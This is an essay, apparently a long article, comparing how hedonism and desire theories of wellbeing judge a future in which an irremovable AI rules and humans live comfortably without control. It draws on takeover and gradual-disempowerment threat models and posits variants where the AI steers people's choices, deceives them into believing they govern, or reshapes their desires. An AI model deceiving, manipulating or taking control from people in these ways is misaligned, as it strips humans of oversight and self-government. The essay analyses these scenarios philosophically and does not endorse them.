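# How rival theories of wellbeing judge a comfortable life without control

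## What is a comfortable life without control, and what does a theory of wellbeing judge?

Much of the debate about extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns human extinction. In another group of outcomes, people survive and live in comfort, but AI systems far more capable than humans make every important decision, and humans cannot regain control. How bad that would be depends partly on what makes a life good for the person who lives it. Philosophers call this kind of goodness wellbeing, or welfare, and have disagreed since antiquity about what it consists of. Some identify it with pleasure, some with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. In ordinary life these accounts tend to lead to similar advice, because people mostly enjoy what they want and want things worth having. They lead to different judgments about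 a comfortable life under AI rule, because such a life can remain pleasant even if people lose much else.

### Where the scenario comes from

The idea is older than any machine that could bring it about. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on what might happen once computers ran the systems society depends on. Minsky thought humans might never get control back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." He added that people could not simply switch off a system that defends a country or runs its economy, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

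In the same article Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, so the remark has little worth as a forecast, but the image has lasted. A pet may be healthy, safe and fond of its owner even though the owner decides nearly everything about its life. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a dog does not know that it is excluded from elections, whereas humans would remember having governed themselves unless someone made sure they did not.

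More recent writers have described a route to the same place with no moment of takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot neglect them for long. Once AI does the work more cheaply, that need disappears, and votes and purchases lose much of their force. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, much like governments with large oil revenues today. The obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence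 could become effectively irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsher and a milder outcome of this process. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, a condition they compare to that of cattle on an industrial farm. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, crime falls and public services improve, but humans gradually lose influence. Elections may continue, with politicians relying on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues cite many Indigenous peoples of North America as a partial precedent. These peoples' artists have better tools and a wider audience than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

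A comfortable life without control is relative disempowerment that has become complete and then remained stable. It is doubtful that it would remain stable. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could plausibly end in extinction, because human flourishing takes substantial resources. How likely the comfortable version is to last is a serious question, but it is separate from what that life would be worth if it did.

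### The test case

In the test case for comparing theories of wellbeing, people are healthy, safe, long-lived and well supplied, and they stay that way. An AI that they cannot remove sets the rules, distributes resources and does every task better than they can.

"Control" can mean personal or collective control. Personal control is a person's power over her own life, such as where she lives, whom she sees and how she spends her days. Collective control is humanity's power over its common future. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws much the same distinction. He calls the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing day-to-day lives incapacitation, and humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation disenfranchisement. (He also discusses domination, or illegitimate power over people, which bears on autonomy.) Disenfranchisement in this sense differs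 from the loss of democracy, because if a single human dictator ran the world on a whim, a human would still be shaping civilisation. Most people have never had more than a tiny share of collective control, which matters for judging how much any one of them loses.

Bales gives some reason to think people could lose collective control and still keep personal control. An AI can become more capable without making anyone less so, just as a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and leaves other people more capable too. An AI that wanted to remove humans as a threat might only have to keep a few dangerous technologies from them, as governments already do. But Bales also notes that a system with very ambitious goals, spanning long periods and large scales, might treat even minor human interference as a threat and suppress it. In the test case, people always lose collective control but sometimes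 keep personal control.

Ana, an invented example, used to design bridges and sit on her town council. She has a daughter and several close friends, and she hopes that humanity will decide its own future. Under the AI, she still lives comfortably and has her daughter and friends. But nobody needs her bridges, because the AI designs better ones, and her council no longer decides anything.

These two losses have different causes. The council is powerless because the AI rules, while Ana's bridges are unnecessary because the AI is the better engineer. The second loss could happen just as easily if humans stayed in charge, although they could choose to keep some of the work for themselves. Ana might have lost some of what she misses anyway, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to losing control.

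The test case has four variants, which differ in what the AI does to Ana's beliefs, choices and desires.

| Variant | Who Ana thinks is in charge | Her private choices | Her desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The AI | Her own | Her own |
| Managed | The AI | The AI steers them | Her own |
| Deceived | Humans | Her own | Her own |
| Reshaped | The AI | Her own | The AI has altered them so that she does not mind |

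In the informed variant, Ana knows her situation and arranges her days as she likes. She may go on designing bridges for pleasure. In the managed variant, the AI also steers her private life, perhaps by showing her some pastimes and acquaintances and hiding others. In the deceived variant, she still goes to council meetings and votes, wrongly believing that her votes decide something. The hollow elections that Kulveit and colleagues describe would put the public in the same position if people didn't notice that the elections were hollow. In the reshaped variant, the AI has removed her hope that humanity will decide its own future, and she is content.

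Each of the last three variants changes one thing about the informed variant, so if a philosopher thinks deceived Ana is worse off than informed Ana, the false belief has to be the reason. Bales mentions a related possibility, in which AI systems influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what humans believe and prefer. He does not count that as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. In the deceived and reshaped variants, the AI rules directly and also influences people's minds so that nobody objects.

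Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is undesirable, noting only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Going further requires an account of what is good for people.

### Wellbeing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is non-instrumentally good for a person. Something is instrumentally good for her if it leads to something else that is good for her, as money does. It is non-instrumentally, or intrinsically, good for her if it makes her life better in itself, as an evening with friends does on most views.

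Control is useful because people who govern themselves can secure their own food and safety and remove bad rulers. In the test case, the AI provides food and safety and never stops, so Ana has most of the benefits of control without having it. If she is still worse off, few explanations remain. Control may be good in itself, or part of something that is, such as achievement. Or it may lead to something no AI can provide, such as pride in one's own town.

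Theories of wellbeing are about what is good for a person, which is different from what is good in other ways. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a merit of the painting, but it does not benefit the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it does not follow that the gift is good for the donor. Likewise, Ana's years on the council may have been admirable and useful to her neighbours, but that does not settle whether they were good for her.

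Some philosophers have asked whether a group can have wellbeing too. If humanity had its own wellbeing, losing collective control might harm humanity without harming any particular human. But the main theories concern individuals, and on them the loss counts only to the extent that it makes lives like Ana's worse.

We can also assess a life as a whole or at a particular moment. Some philosophers think the order of events matters, so a life that starts badly and improves may be better than one that starts well and declines, even if the total wellbeing is the same. Ana had a career before the AI took over, but her daughter may never have one, so a judgment of Ana's years under the AI is a better guide to her daughter's life as a whole than to Ana's.

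### Bad lives and lives that fall short

Wellbeing can be negative. If a person is in terrible agony that will never end, her life is worse for her than no life at all. A life at the neutral level, which is set at zero by convention, is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

A life can be much worse than the best one available and still be well above zero, the point below which a person would be better off with no life. Suppose the best life open to Ana would score 100. If her life under the AI scores 60, she has a good life with a shortfall of 40. If it scores minus 5, the shortfall is 105 and she would be better off with no life. A critic who shows that Ana has lost something precious may justify lowering her score from 100 to 60, or to 20. To justify a score below zero, the critic must show either that what remains is nearly worthless or that her situation contains something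 positively bad. Showing that something bad is present is different from showing that something good is missing.

"The best life open to her" means the best life Ana could feasibly have had, presumably with the same medicine and much the same machines, in a world where people still decided what to do with them. It doesn't mean the life she used to lead, with its shorter span and ordinary illnesses, because the AI may well have improved on that. So Ana may be better off than she has ever been and still have a large shortfall.

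There are therefore two questions to answer under each theory: is Ana's life above the neutral level, and how far does it fall short of the best life open to her? Both answers feed into the loss ratio, a measure of how close an outcome comes to extinction, but they are also useful separately, because two theorists can agree on one and disagree sharply on the other. For a few philosophers, the answer to the first question doesn't depend on AI. David Benatar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, holds that existence always has negative value overall for the individual who exists. On his view, Ana's life is below the neutral level, but it was also below that level before the loss of control, so the loss doesn't explain why.

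### Three families of theory

The usual classification comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who set it out in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism is the view that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonists count the enjoyment of activities such as solving a problem or helping a friend as pleasure, along with bodily pleasures.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. In the standard versions, a desire is satisfied when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she ever finds out.

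Objective-list theories hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so defenders of these theories can accept everything a hedonist finds good in Ana's life and still ask what other goods it contains.

Some rival theories don't fit this scheme well, including those that say a good life depends on exercising human capacities, having real freedom to choose, or succeeding by one's own values. They need separate treatment because control may play a different role in each.

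### What wellbeing leaves out

Even a correct theory of wellbeing would settle how bad the test case is only if combined with welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value. For a welfarist, if nobody is worse off, then nothing of value is missing.

Many people would resist that. Suppose that in the deceived variant, Ana's council would have passed exactly the rules the AI imposed, and Ana never learns the truth. Someone might grant that she is no worse off and still think that she and her neighbours have suffered an injustice, because the decision was theirs to make. Someone might also think that people an AI keeps as pets have lost their dignity, a standing they ought to have, however well they fare.

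Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below its present level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. They might mean that people would live much worse than they could have, though no worse than today. They might also be making a claim about humanity's history that is true no matter how well each person fares. Only the first claim depends on a theory of wellbeing, and theorists of different schools will disagree about it.

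The distinction between wellbeing and value as a whole also means that a favourable verdict on Ana's life would not by itself justify the AI's rule. A hedonist could conclude that she has lost no wellbeing and still oppose that rule as unjust, unless he is also a welfarist.

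## Does hedonism find anything missing?

Hedonists judge Ana's life by how it feels to live it. If informed Ana enjoys her daughter, her friends and the bridges she designs for fun, and rarely thinks about the council, a hedonist will conclude that her life is good for her and that she may have lost nothing. Hedonists value control as a cause of pleasure, much like money or good weather, so losing it harms Ana only if she ends up feeling worse.

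### Bentham's sum

The simplest form of hedonism comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism. Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends mainly on its intensity and duration. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, describes the resulting theory, quantitative hedonism, as the view that the best life is the one with the most units of pleasure left after subtracting the units of pain.

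Suppose that in the informed variant Ana has 70 units of pleasure a year and 10 of pain, 8 of it from regret that humans no longer govern themselves. Her balance is 60. In the deceived variant she has no such regret and gains perhaps 5 units of pleasure from winning votes that she thinks matter, so her balance is 73. In the reshaped variant she has neither the regret nor the extra pleasure, so her balance is 68. A quantitative hedonist therefore ranks both variants above the informed one and counts the lie as a benefit to her.

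The managed variant could give Ana less pleasure or more. She may resent being steered if she notices. But hedonists have long recognised that people who consciously aim at their own pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in what they are doing (the "paradox of hedonism"). If an AI quietly steered Ana towards congenial people and absorbing hobbies, she would not need to aim at pleasure herself.

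On these figures, Ana's life is well above the neutral level in every variant. How far it falls short is harder to judge, because a comfortable life is much less pleasant than the best one imaginable. If a self-governing humanity would have used the same technology to give her 200 units a year, the AI's 60 leaves her 140 short. If self-government would have brought bitter politics and harmful mistakes, and a balance of only 50, she is better off under the AI than in the best alternative open to her. Hedonists who agree about what is good for people can still disagree about which of these would have happened.

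### Boredom, humiliation and fear

The test case guarantees health, safety and supplies, but not that people will feel good. A hedonist would change their favourable verdict if life under the AI turned out unpleasant in ways that medicine and money do not fix.

Ana might be bored. Her work and her council gave her difficult problems that other people needed solved, and designing bridges for fun may not hold her attention for decades. Boredom is a mild pain, but in Bentham's sum a mild pain that lasts all day for a very long life adds up. She could also feel humiliated every day because the AI does everything better and nobody needs her. She might also be afraid, because although the AI has been kind so far, she cannot remove it and may be unable to check what it will do next.

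These feelings would vary between the variants. Deceived Ana has no reason to fear a ruler she doesn't know about, but she may be just as bored, and she still knows that the AI is the better engineer. Reshaped Ana no longer minds who rules, but if the AI removed only her hope for humanity's future, her afternoons are still empty. Ana's daughter never had a council seat, so she may feel no regret in any variant.

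With 70 units of pleasure, Ana would need more than 70 units of boredom, humiliation and fear to fall below the neutral level. Smaller amounts would only increase her shortfall. It is hard to say how large these feelings would be, because nobody has lived under such a ruler and the nearest ordinary comparisons, such as unemployment, usually involve losing income too.

### Haydn and the oyster

The Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle called the hedonism in utilitarianism a "philosophy of swine", because it puts animal pleasures on a level with the appreciation of art. The philosopher Roger Crisp turned this complaint into a thought experiment. A soul waiting to be born can choose between two lives. One is the rich life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77. The other is the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels only a very faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes.

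If Haydn's 77-year life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, it contains 7,700 in all. An oyster that feels a hundredth of a unit a year will have had more pleasure than Haydn after 770,000 years. If its pleasure were fainter, it would only have to live longer. Yet many people say they would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived.

Crisp doesn't regard this argument as conclusive, and some people accept that a long enough oyster life would be better. It is also hard to imagine 770,000 years of anything. A reader who imagines being bored inside the shell has added an unpleasant feeling that the oyster doesn't have.

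Ana's life differs from the oyster's because she can still listen to Haydn. The best life open to her would also presumably come with the same medicine and last just as long, so her current life has no extra years to make up for its milder pleasures. The comparison would fit a variant in which the AI dulled people until warmth and food satisfied them. By Bentham's sum, even that could leave them better off if it made them live long enough.

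John Stuart Mill, who inherited Bentham's hedonism, tried to avoid such results by judging pleasures by their quality as well as their intensity and duration. He argued that some pleasures are by their nature more valuable than others, so the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. He left the comparison to "competent judges" who have experienced both kinds.

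Mill would not judge Ana's life by its comfort alone. She keeps many of the higher pleasures, including books, music and conversation, but loses the enjoyment of governing with her neighbours and doing work that others need. If nothing else can replace that enjoyment, her loss is serious. Informed Ana is a competent judge because she has known life with and without that enjoyment. Her daughter is not a competent judge, and reshaped Ana's opinion is weak evidence because the AI has altered what she wants. In the managed variant, much depends on whether the AI steers people towards higher pleasures or towards whatever keeps them quiet.

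A well-known objection to Mill is that if a noble pleasure is better without being more pleasant, then nobility adds value of its own, and Mill is no longer a strict hedonist. He could reply that nobility makes the pleasure more pleasant. But then Ana, who is deceived but enjoys council meetings exactly as she used to, seems to have the higher pleasure in full.

### The experience machine

For decades, most philosophers thought Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contained a decisive argument against every theory on which only feelings matter. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted by stimulating their brains while they floated in a tank. A user could seem to write a great novel or make a friend, and while connected would believe it was really happening. Nozick asked readers to assume that the machine works and that others can connect too,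 so nobody has to stay unconnected to look after other people. He expected most people to refuse to connect.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out a simple form of the argument. If pleasure were all that mattered to wellbeing, nearly everyone who thought sensibly about the offer would accept it. Most would refuse, so hedonism is false. This form is weak because people can be wrong about what is good for them. A better version treats the refusals as evidence. Most people seem to care about reality for its own sake, and according to this version, the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them.

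The test case lacks almost everything that makes the experience machine disturbing. Ana's daughter and friends are real people who love her, and she really does swim and play the piano. In the informed variant, she also knows who rules. In the deceived variant, she is wrong about something large, but most of her private life is still what she believes it to be. That variant is closer to Shelly Kagan's example of the deceived businessman, who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for personal gain. Deceived Ana is much better off than he is, because her neighbours believe the same falsehood and their affection is genuine.

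Nozick's book also describes a less famous device, the "result machine", which would produce in the world the same consequences as any action its user wished to take (Agheli 2020, *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate*). The AI in the test case is close to a result machine for all of humanity. It builds the bridges and settles the disputes, so people no longer do these things themselves. A hedonist would ask only whether people enjoyed doing them.

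The test case is worse than Nozick's in one respect, because Ana never chose the AI and cannot get rid of it. In a 1989 version of Nozick's case, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and people are free to decline. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns readers against thinking of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, because the film also stirs up the desire for political freedom and the desire not to be exploited. Nozick's thought experiment excludes these desires to isolate the value of reality, so people's answers to it are poor evidence about the loss of collective control.

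### Why people refuse

Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine, but experiments since 2010 suggest that they do so only partly because they value reality. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the original scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

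In 2010, Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and whether they wanted to leave it. The versions differed in the life that awaited them outside, and about 24 students answered each one. When that life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% chose to stay. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The bias would favour whichever life people took to be their current one, which is reality in the original scenario and the machine in his.

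The Monaco result supports him better than the prison result does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in a reversed scenario, but that figure comes from the prison version, and people have good reasons to avoid prison. Basil Smith, another philosopher, objected in 2011 that the groups were too small. He also argued that people who leave the machine lose their friends and familiar places, so wanting to stay may be rational.

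Weijers tried to remove status quo bias altogether. He asked 77 students what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55% chose the machine for him. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributes about 16 points of the roughly 40-percentage-point shift from Nozick's scenario to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger and 12 to balancing the status quo. This suggests that status quo bias is real but explains less than a third of the shift.

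Boris's case is flawed too, because someone could think reality is good for him and still judge that the far greater pleasure of life in the machine outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose one for Boris. Reality was the choice of 73. The survey had no option for saying that the lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

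Buscicchi has a stronger criticism, which he calls the freebie problem. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, so anyone who suspects even slightly that reality might matter will choose it, just as one would take a free lottery ticket. Rowland's result shows that few people are certain that only pleasure matters, but not how much pleasure they would give up for reality, which we would need to know to estimate the harm of a deception that makes Ana happier.

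People may also reject the machine because the technology is unfamiliar. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when they replaced the machine with a pill. But the pill changes how people feel without hiding the world from them, so acceptance may have risen because people stay in contact with reality, not because a pill is more familiar. That contact also makes the pill closer to the test case than the machine is. Like reshaped Ana, someone who takes the pill lives among real people in a real world, with feelings that may not suit the situation.

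Weijers's newer surveys suggest that much of the attraction of reality comes from the people in it. Of 140 Americans surveyed online, 42% thought it would be best for them to enter an experience machine permanently. In a separate group of 101, who were asked to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% thought so. Ana still has her family and friends, who are the reason many people refuse the machine.

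The experiments provide only weak evidence that control affected people's choices. In an early version of Boris's story, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for him. Weijers later changed the wording so that people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and about 55% chose it. The gap is small, and the two groups were different.

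Philosophers are not clearly better judges of these cases. In *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2018), Guido Löhr found that the philosophers he tested were only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the scenario, and ignored its stipulations about as often. Ordinary judgments about wellbeing may even favor hedonism. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that people's use of phrases such as "doing well" and "good life" depended far more on a person's inner state than on her outward circumstances. This fits hedonism, but also other theories that give mental states most of the weight.

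De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that psychological biases may explain why people refuse the machine, and now mentions risk aversion as well. The experiments show that Nozick's example is a weaker objection to hedonism than it once seemed, but they don't prove that hedonism is true. Many people who choose the machine may do so for the extra pleasure while believing they are giving up something else of value.

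### Discounting false pleasures

Some hedonists accept that reality matters and try to fit it into the theory. The American philosopher Fred Feldman does this with attitudinal hedonism, which treats pleasure as an attitude of enjoying or being pleased about something, for example that one's daughter has come home. Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a sensation, but eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not seem to share any one sensation. What a person is pleased about may be true or false. In a truth-adjusted version of the theory, which Feldman set out in 2004, pleasure taken in something true is worth more than equal pleasure taken in something false.

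Suppose 15 of deceived Ana's 75 units of pleasure depend on her belief that the council decides things, and that false pleasures count at a fifth of their normal value. (Both figures are invented.) Those 15 units are then worth 3, and her balance falls from 73 to 61, almost the same as informed Ana's 60. Her pleasure in her daughter and her friends keeps its full value because she is not mistaken about them. The adjustment cancels most of her gain from the lie, but her life remains a good one.

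Adjusting for truth makes no difference to reshaped Ana's score, because she knows who rules and the things she is happy about are real. To criticise her situation, a hedonist needs another adjustment, such as the one in Fanciullo (2020), where enjoying something counts for more if the thing is objectively worthwhile. That would lower her score if the AI had taught her to prefer trivial pastimes, but would not change it if the AI had only removed her hope for humanity's future and left her other enjoyments alone.

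Critics can object, as they do to Mill, that truth or worth now helps determine wellbeing, which hedonists said depended on pleasure alone. Feldman's theory still differs from an objective list, because a truth that gives Ana no pleasure adds nothing to her wellbeing. On this view, learning that the AI is in charge would be good for her only if she took enough pleasure in what was true to make up for the regret.

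### Why control might only seem good in itself

Hedonists who don't want to adjust their theory can try to explain away the feeling that something is missing. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the desire to stay out of the experience machine comes from the pursuit of pleasure. This requires a strong claim about human motivation, and people who knowingly turn down a more pleasant life look like evidence against it. It is easier to believe the weaker claim that people refuse partly to avoid the distress they feel at the thought of connecting.

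Crisp suggests a better reply based on the paradox of hedonism. People get more pleasure from reading or playing games if they believe these activities are valuable in themselves. The belief is useful even if false, so hedonists can explain why nearly everyone holds it.

The same explanation works for control. Through most of history, people without power have depended on the goodwill of those who had it, and have often suffered for it. Someone who valued control for its own sake would usually be safer, because she would keep it even when she couldn't see its benefits and a ruler who promised comfort might otherwise have talked her out of it. The test case removes the danger, because the AI never stops providing. But Ana formed her attitude in a world where the danger was real, so her sense of loss may be a good habit that she no longer needs.

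This is a plausible explanation of where the attitude came from, but a useful belief can also be true. One could give a similar explanation of pleasure, which drew our ancestors towards food and company whether or not it had any value in itself. Hedonists usually answer that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good without consulting intuitions about imaginary cases. Their opponents may reply that they are just as sure that being deceived is bad. Crisp calls such disagreements stand-offs and thinks philosophers have been too quick to settle this one against hedonism.

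The reply also implies that Ana would be better off in the informed variant if the AI removed her belief in the value of control, as it does in the reshaped variant. If the belief was only ever useful for protecting her pleasure, it now only makes her sad, since she can do nothing to regain control. Anyone who thinks removing it would make Ana's life worse for her has a reason to doubt hedonism that doesn't depend on Nozick's machine.

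## What do desire theories say about people who are given what they want?

Desire theorists may approve of Ana's life less readily than hedonists do. The AI gives people health, safety and leisure, which nearly everyone wants, but people also want things that nobody can give them.

### What an AI can and cannot supply

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, identifies two claims that desire theories share. The first is that only the satisfaction of a person's desires makes her life better in itself, and only their frustration makes it worse. The second is that the benefit or harm is proportional to the strength of the desire.

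Desire theorists usually count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player to hear the Pixies. Hearing the band makes him better off, and turning on the player adds nothing further. If Ana wanted her council seat only so that someone would mend the roads, she has lost nothing, because the AI mends them. If she also wanted to help run her town for its own sake, she has lost something that good roads don't replace. Many people's political desires are probably a mixture of the two, and they may not know how much each matters to them until someone else delivers the results they wanted.

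Exactly what a person wants also matters. The AI can satisfy Ana's desire "that the bridge exists" by building the bridge. It cannot satisfy her desire "that I design a bridge people need" that way, because once the AI can build a better one, nobody needs hers. It could leave a river without a bridge until she finished her drawings, but then people would need her bridge only because the AI was holding back its own, which is probably not what she wanted. Similarly, the AI can satisfy a desire that the town have sensible rules by writing them itself, but it cannot satisfy a desire that the townspeople make the rules that way.

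Suppose Ana wants six things for their own sake, with invented strengths on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What Ana wants | Strength | In the informed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | 9 | Satisfied |
| Close friends | 9 | Satisfied |
| Her daughter's success | 10 | Satisfied |
| Work that people need | 7 | Frustrated |
| A say in how her town is run | 5 | Frustrated |
| That humanity decide its own future | 6 | Frustrated |

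Ana's satisfied desires add up to 28 out of 46, or 61%. If frustrated desires count against her, as they do in most versions, her net score is 28 minus 18, or 10 out of a possible 46. Philosophers dispute whether a desire about humanity counts towards Ana's own wellbeing.

Both figures describe the same life, but they differ in how they count an unsatisfied desire. If it is only a benefit Ana misses, she is 18 points short of a life in which she gets everything she wants. If it also harms her, she is 36 points short. Some desire theorists take a middle position, that a person is harmed only by getting something they are averse to. On this view, having a ruler is bad for Ana if she hates it, but not if she merely wants a say in her town and lacks one.

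Only part of the shortfall comes from losing control. Even if humans were still in charge, people might not need Ana's bridges, so the best life open to her might satisfy every desire except the one for needed work. That life would have a net score of 32, and losing control would account for 22 points of the shortfall.

The entry for her daughter depends on what Ana means by "success". If she wants her daughter to be happy and well liked, the AI's world may satisfy that desire. If she wants her daughter to do something that other people depend on, her strongest desire counts as frustrated and her net score falls to minus 10, which is below the neutral level.

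### Actual and informed desires

So far the count has used Ana's actual desires, which may rest on mistakes. Heathwood's handbook chapter, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Informed-desire theorists say that what is good for him is what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts, apart from facts about what is good. (The informed variant of the test case is something else. Ana knows who rules there, but may be ignorant about much besides.)

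Heathwood thinks the simpler theory can account for the pie case. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man because he badly wants it, but it is bad for him overall because the resulting illness will frustrate many of his other desires.

Better information could strengthen or weaken Ana's desires. She might want humanity to decide its own future partly because she assumes people would do it decently. If so, a vivid understanding of the wars they would have fought might weaken that desire. But if she wants self-government for its own sake, facts about its results may not affect the desire at all.

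An AI that knew people far better than they know themselves could also use this theory to justify giving them things they don't want. The philosopher James Griffin similarly objected that a fully informed version of himself might love caviar, but giving it to the actual Griffin, who has not acquired the taste, would not benefit him. The usual answer is to ask what a fully informed Ana would want for the actual Ana, as an adviser might. But as Heathwood points out, such an adviser might despise her ignorant former self and wish her ill. If we stipulate that the adviser wants what is good for Ana, the theory becomes circular, because it was supposed to explain what is good for her.

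### Summing desires or comparing whole lives

In the managed variant, the AI could raise Ana's score by giving her new desires that are easy to satisfy, even if it satisfied none of the desires she already has.

In the appendix *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would not be unpleasant in itself, but it would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. You would always have plenty of the drug, and taking it would be neither pleasant nor painful.

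Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. On a summative theory, the addiction is good for you. Your desire not to be an addict is frustrated, but the stronger desire for the drug, which you satisfy each morning, outweighs it. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible.

The AI could do much the same to Ana with a daily puzzle. Suppose her table describes a single day, and the AI gives her a craving of strength 8 for the puzzle and always supplies it. She wishes with strength 5 that she didn't have the craving. Her net score rises from 10 to 13, even though she doesn't enjoy the puzzle and would rather not crave it.

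Parfit objects to excluding desires that a person would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, and so under this rule great pain would not be bad for him. Counting only desires that people want to have would leave out animals and people who never think about their desires.

Parfit prefers a global theory, which counts only a person's preferences about her life, or a part of it, considered as a whole. In his example, a drug addict would prefer a life without the addiction, both before and after the first injection, so on this theory the addiction is bad for him. Parfit also imagines choosing between fifty excellent years and an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. A summative theory, which adds up the fulfilment of separate desires, ranks the second life higher if it lasts long enough, but most people would probably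 prefer the fifty years.

To apply the global theory to Ana, we would describe the two whole lives to her and ask which she preferred. Her answer might not match the totals in the table. She might rank humanity's future above several things she wants more strongly from day to day, or she might accept a powerless council if it meant a long and healthy life for her daughter. To place her life above or below the neutral level, we would also have to ask whether she preferred it to no life at all.

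Some people have no preferences about their whole lives, and it isn't obvious that these should always override what a person wants at the time. Heathwood suggests a different answer to the addiction case. "Wanting" something can mean that it truly appeals to us or only that we are disposed to go after it, and the addict wants the drug only in the second, weaker sense. Under a theory that counts only what truly appeals to people, an AI would also get no credit for the hours they spend on pastimes they feel driven to but don't much like.

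### Does Ana have to know?

Desire theorists and hedonists disagree about the deceived variant, in which Ana wrongly believes that her votes decide things. She still has no say in her town, so on the standard desire theory the lie gives her nothing she wanted.

Deception may also lower a person's wellbeing. Parfit notes that a person can strongly want not to be deceived, and that deception frustrates this desire even if he never discovers it. If Ana has such a desire with strength 4, informed Ana's net score rises to 14 and deceived Ana's falls to 6, whereas the hedonist's sum put deceived Ana ahead.

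Some desire theorists would reverse this result. The standard theory implies that events a person never hears about can benefit her, which many people find hard to believe. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, proposes that a satisfied desire counts only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. The theory he then develops requires only that she believe it is satisfied, even if she is wrong. She benefits whenever she wants something for its own sake and believes that she has it, and she is harmed whenever she believes that she lacks it. Deceived Ana wrongly believes that she has a say, that humanity governs itself and that nobody is deceiving her. Only her desire for needed work still counts against her, so her net score is 36, compared with 14 for informed Ana.

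Heathwood accepts this kind of result. He argues that pleasure is wanting something and believing that one has it, so his version of desire theory is the same as attitudinal hedonism. He would say that a deceived life can contain plenty of wellbeing while doing badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. Anyone who thinks the lie itself makes Ana worse off will object to his theory for the same reason they object to hedonism.

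A desire theory can require awareness without implying that false beliefs benefit people. According to *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a satisfied desire benefits a person only if she is aware both that she has the desire and that things are as she wants. On this view, Ana gets no benefit from the council when she is deceived, because she cannot be aware of something that isn't the case.

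### If the AI changes what people want

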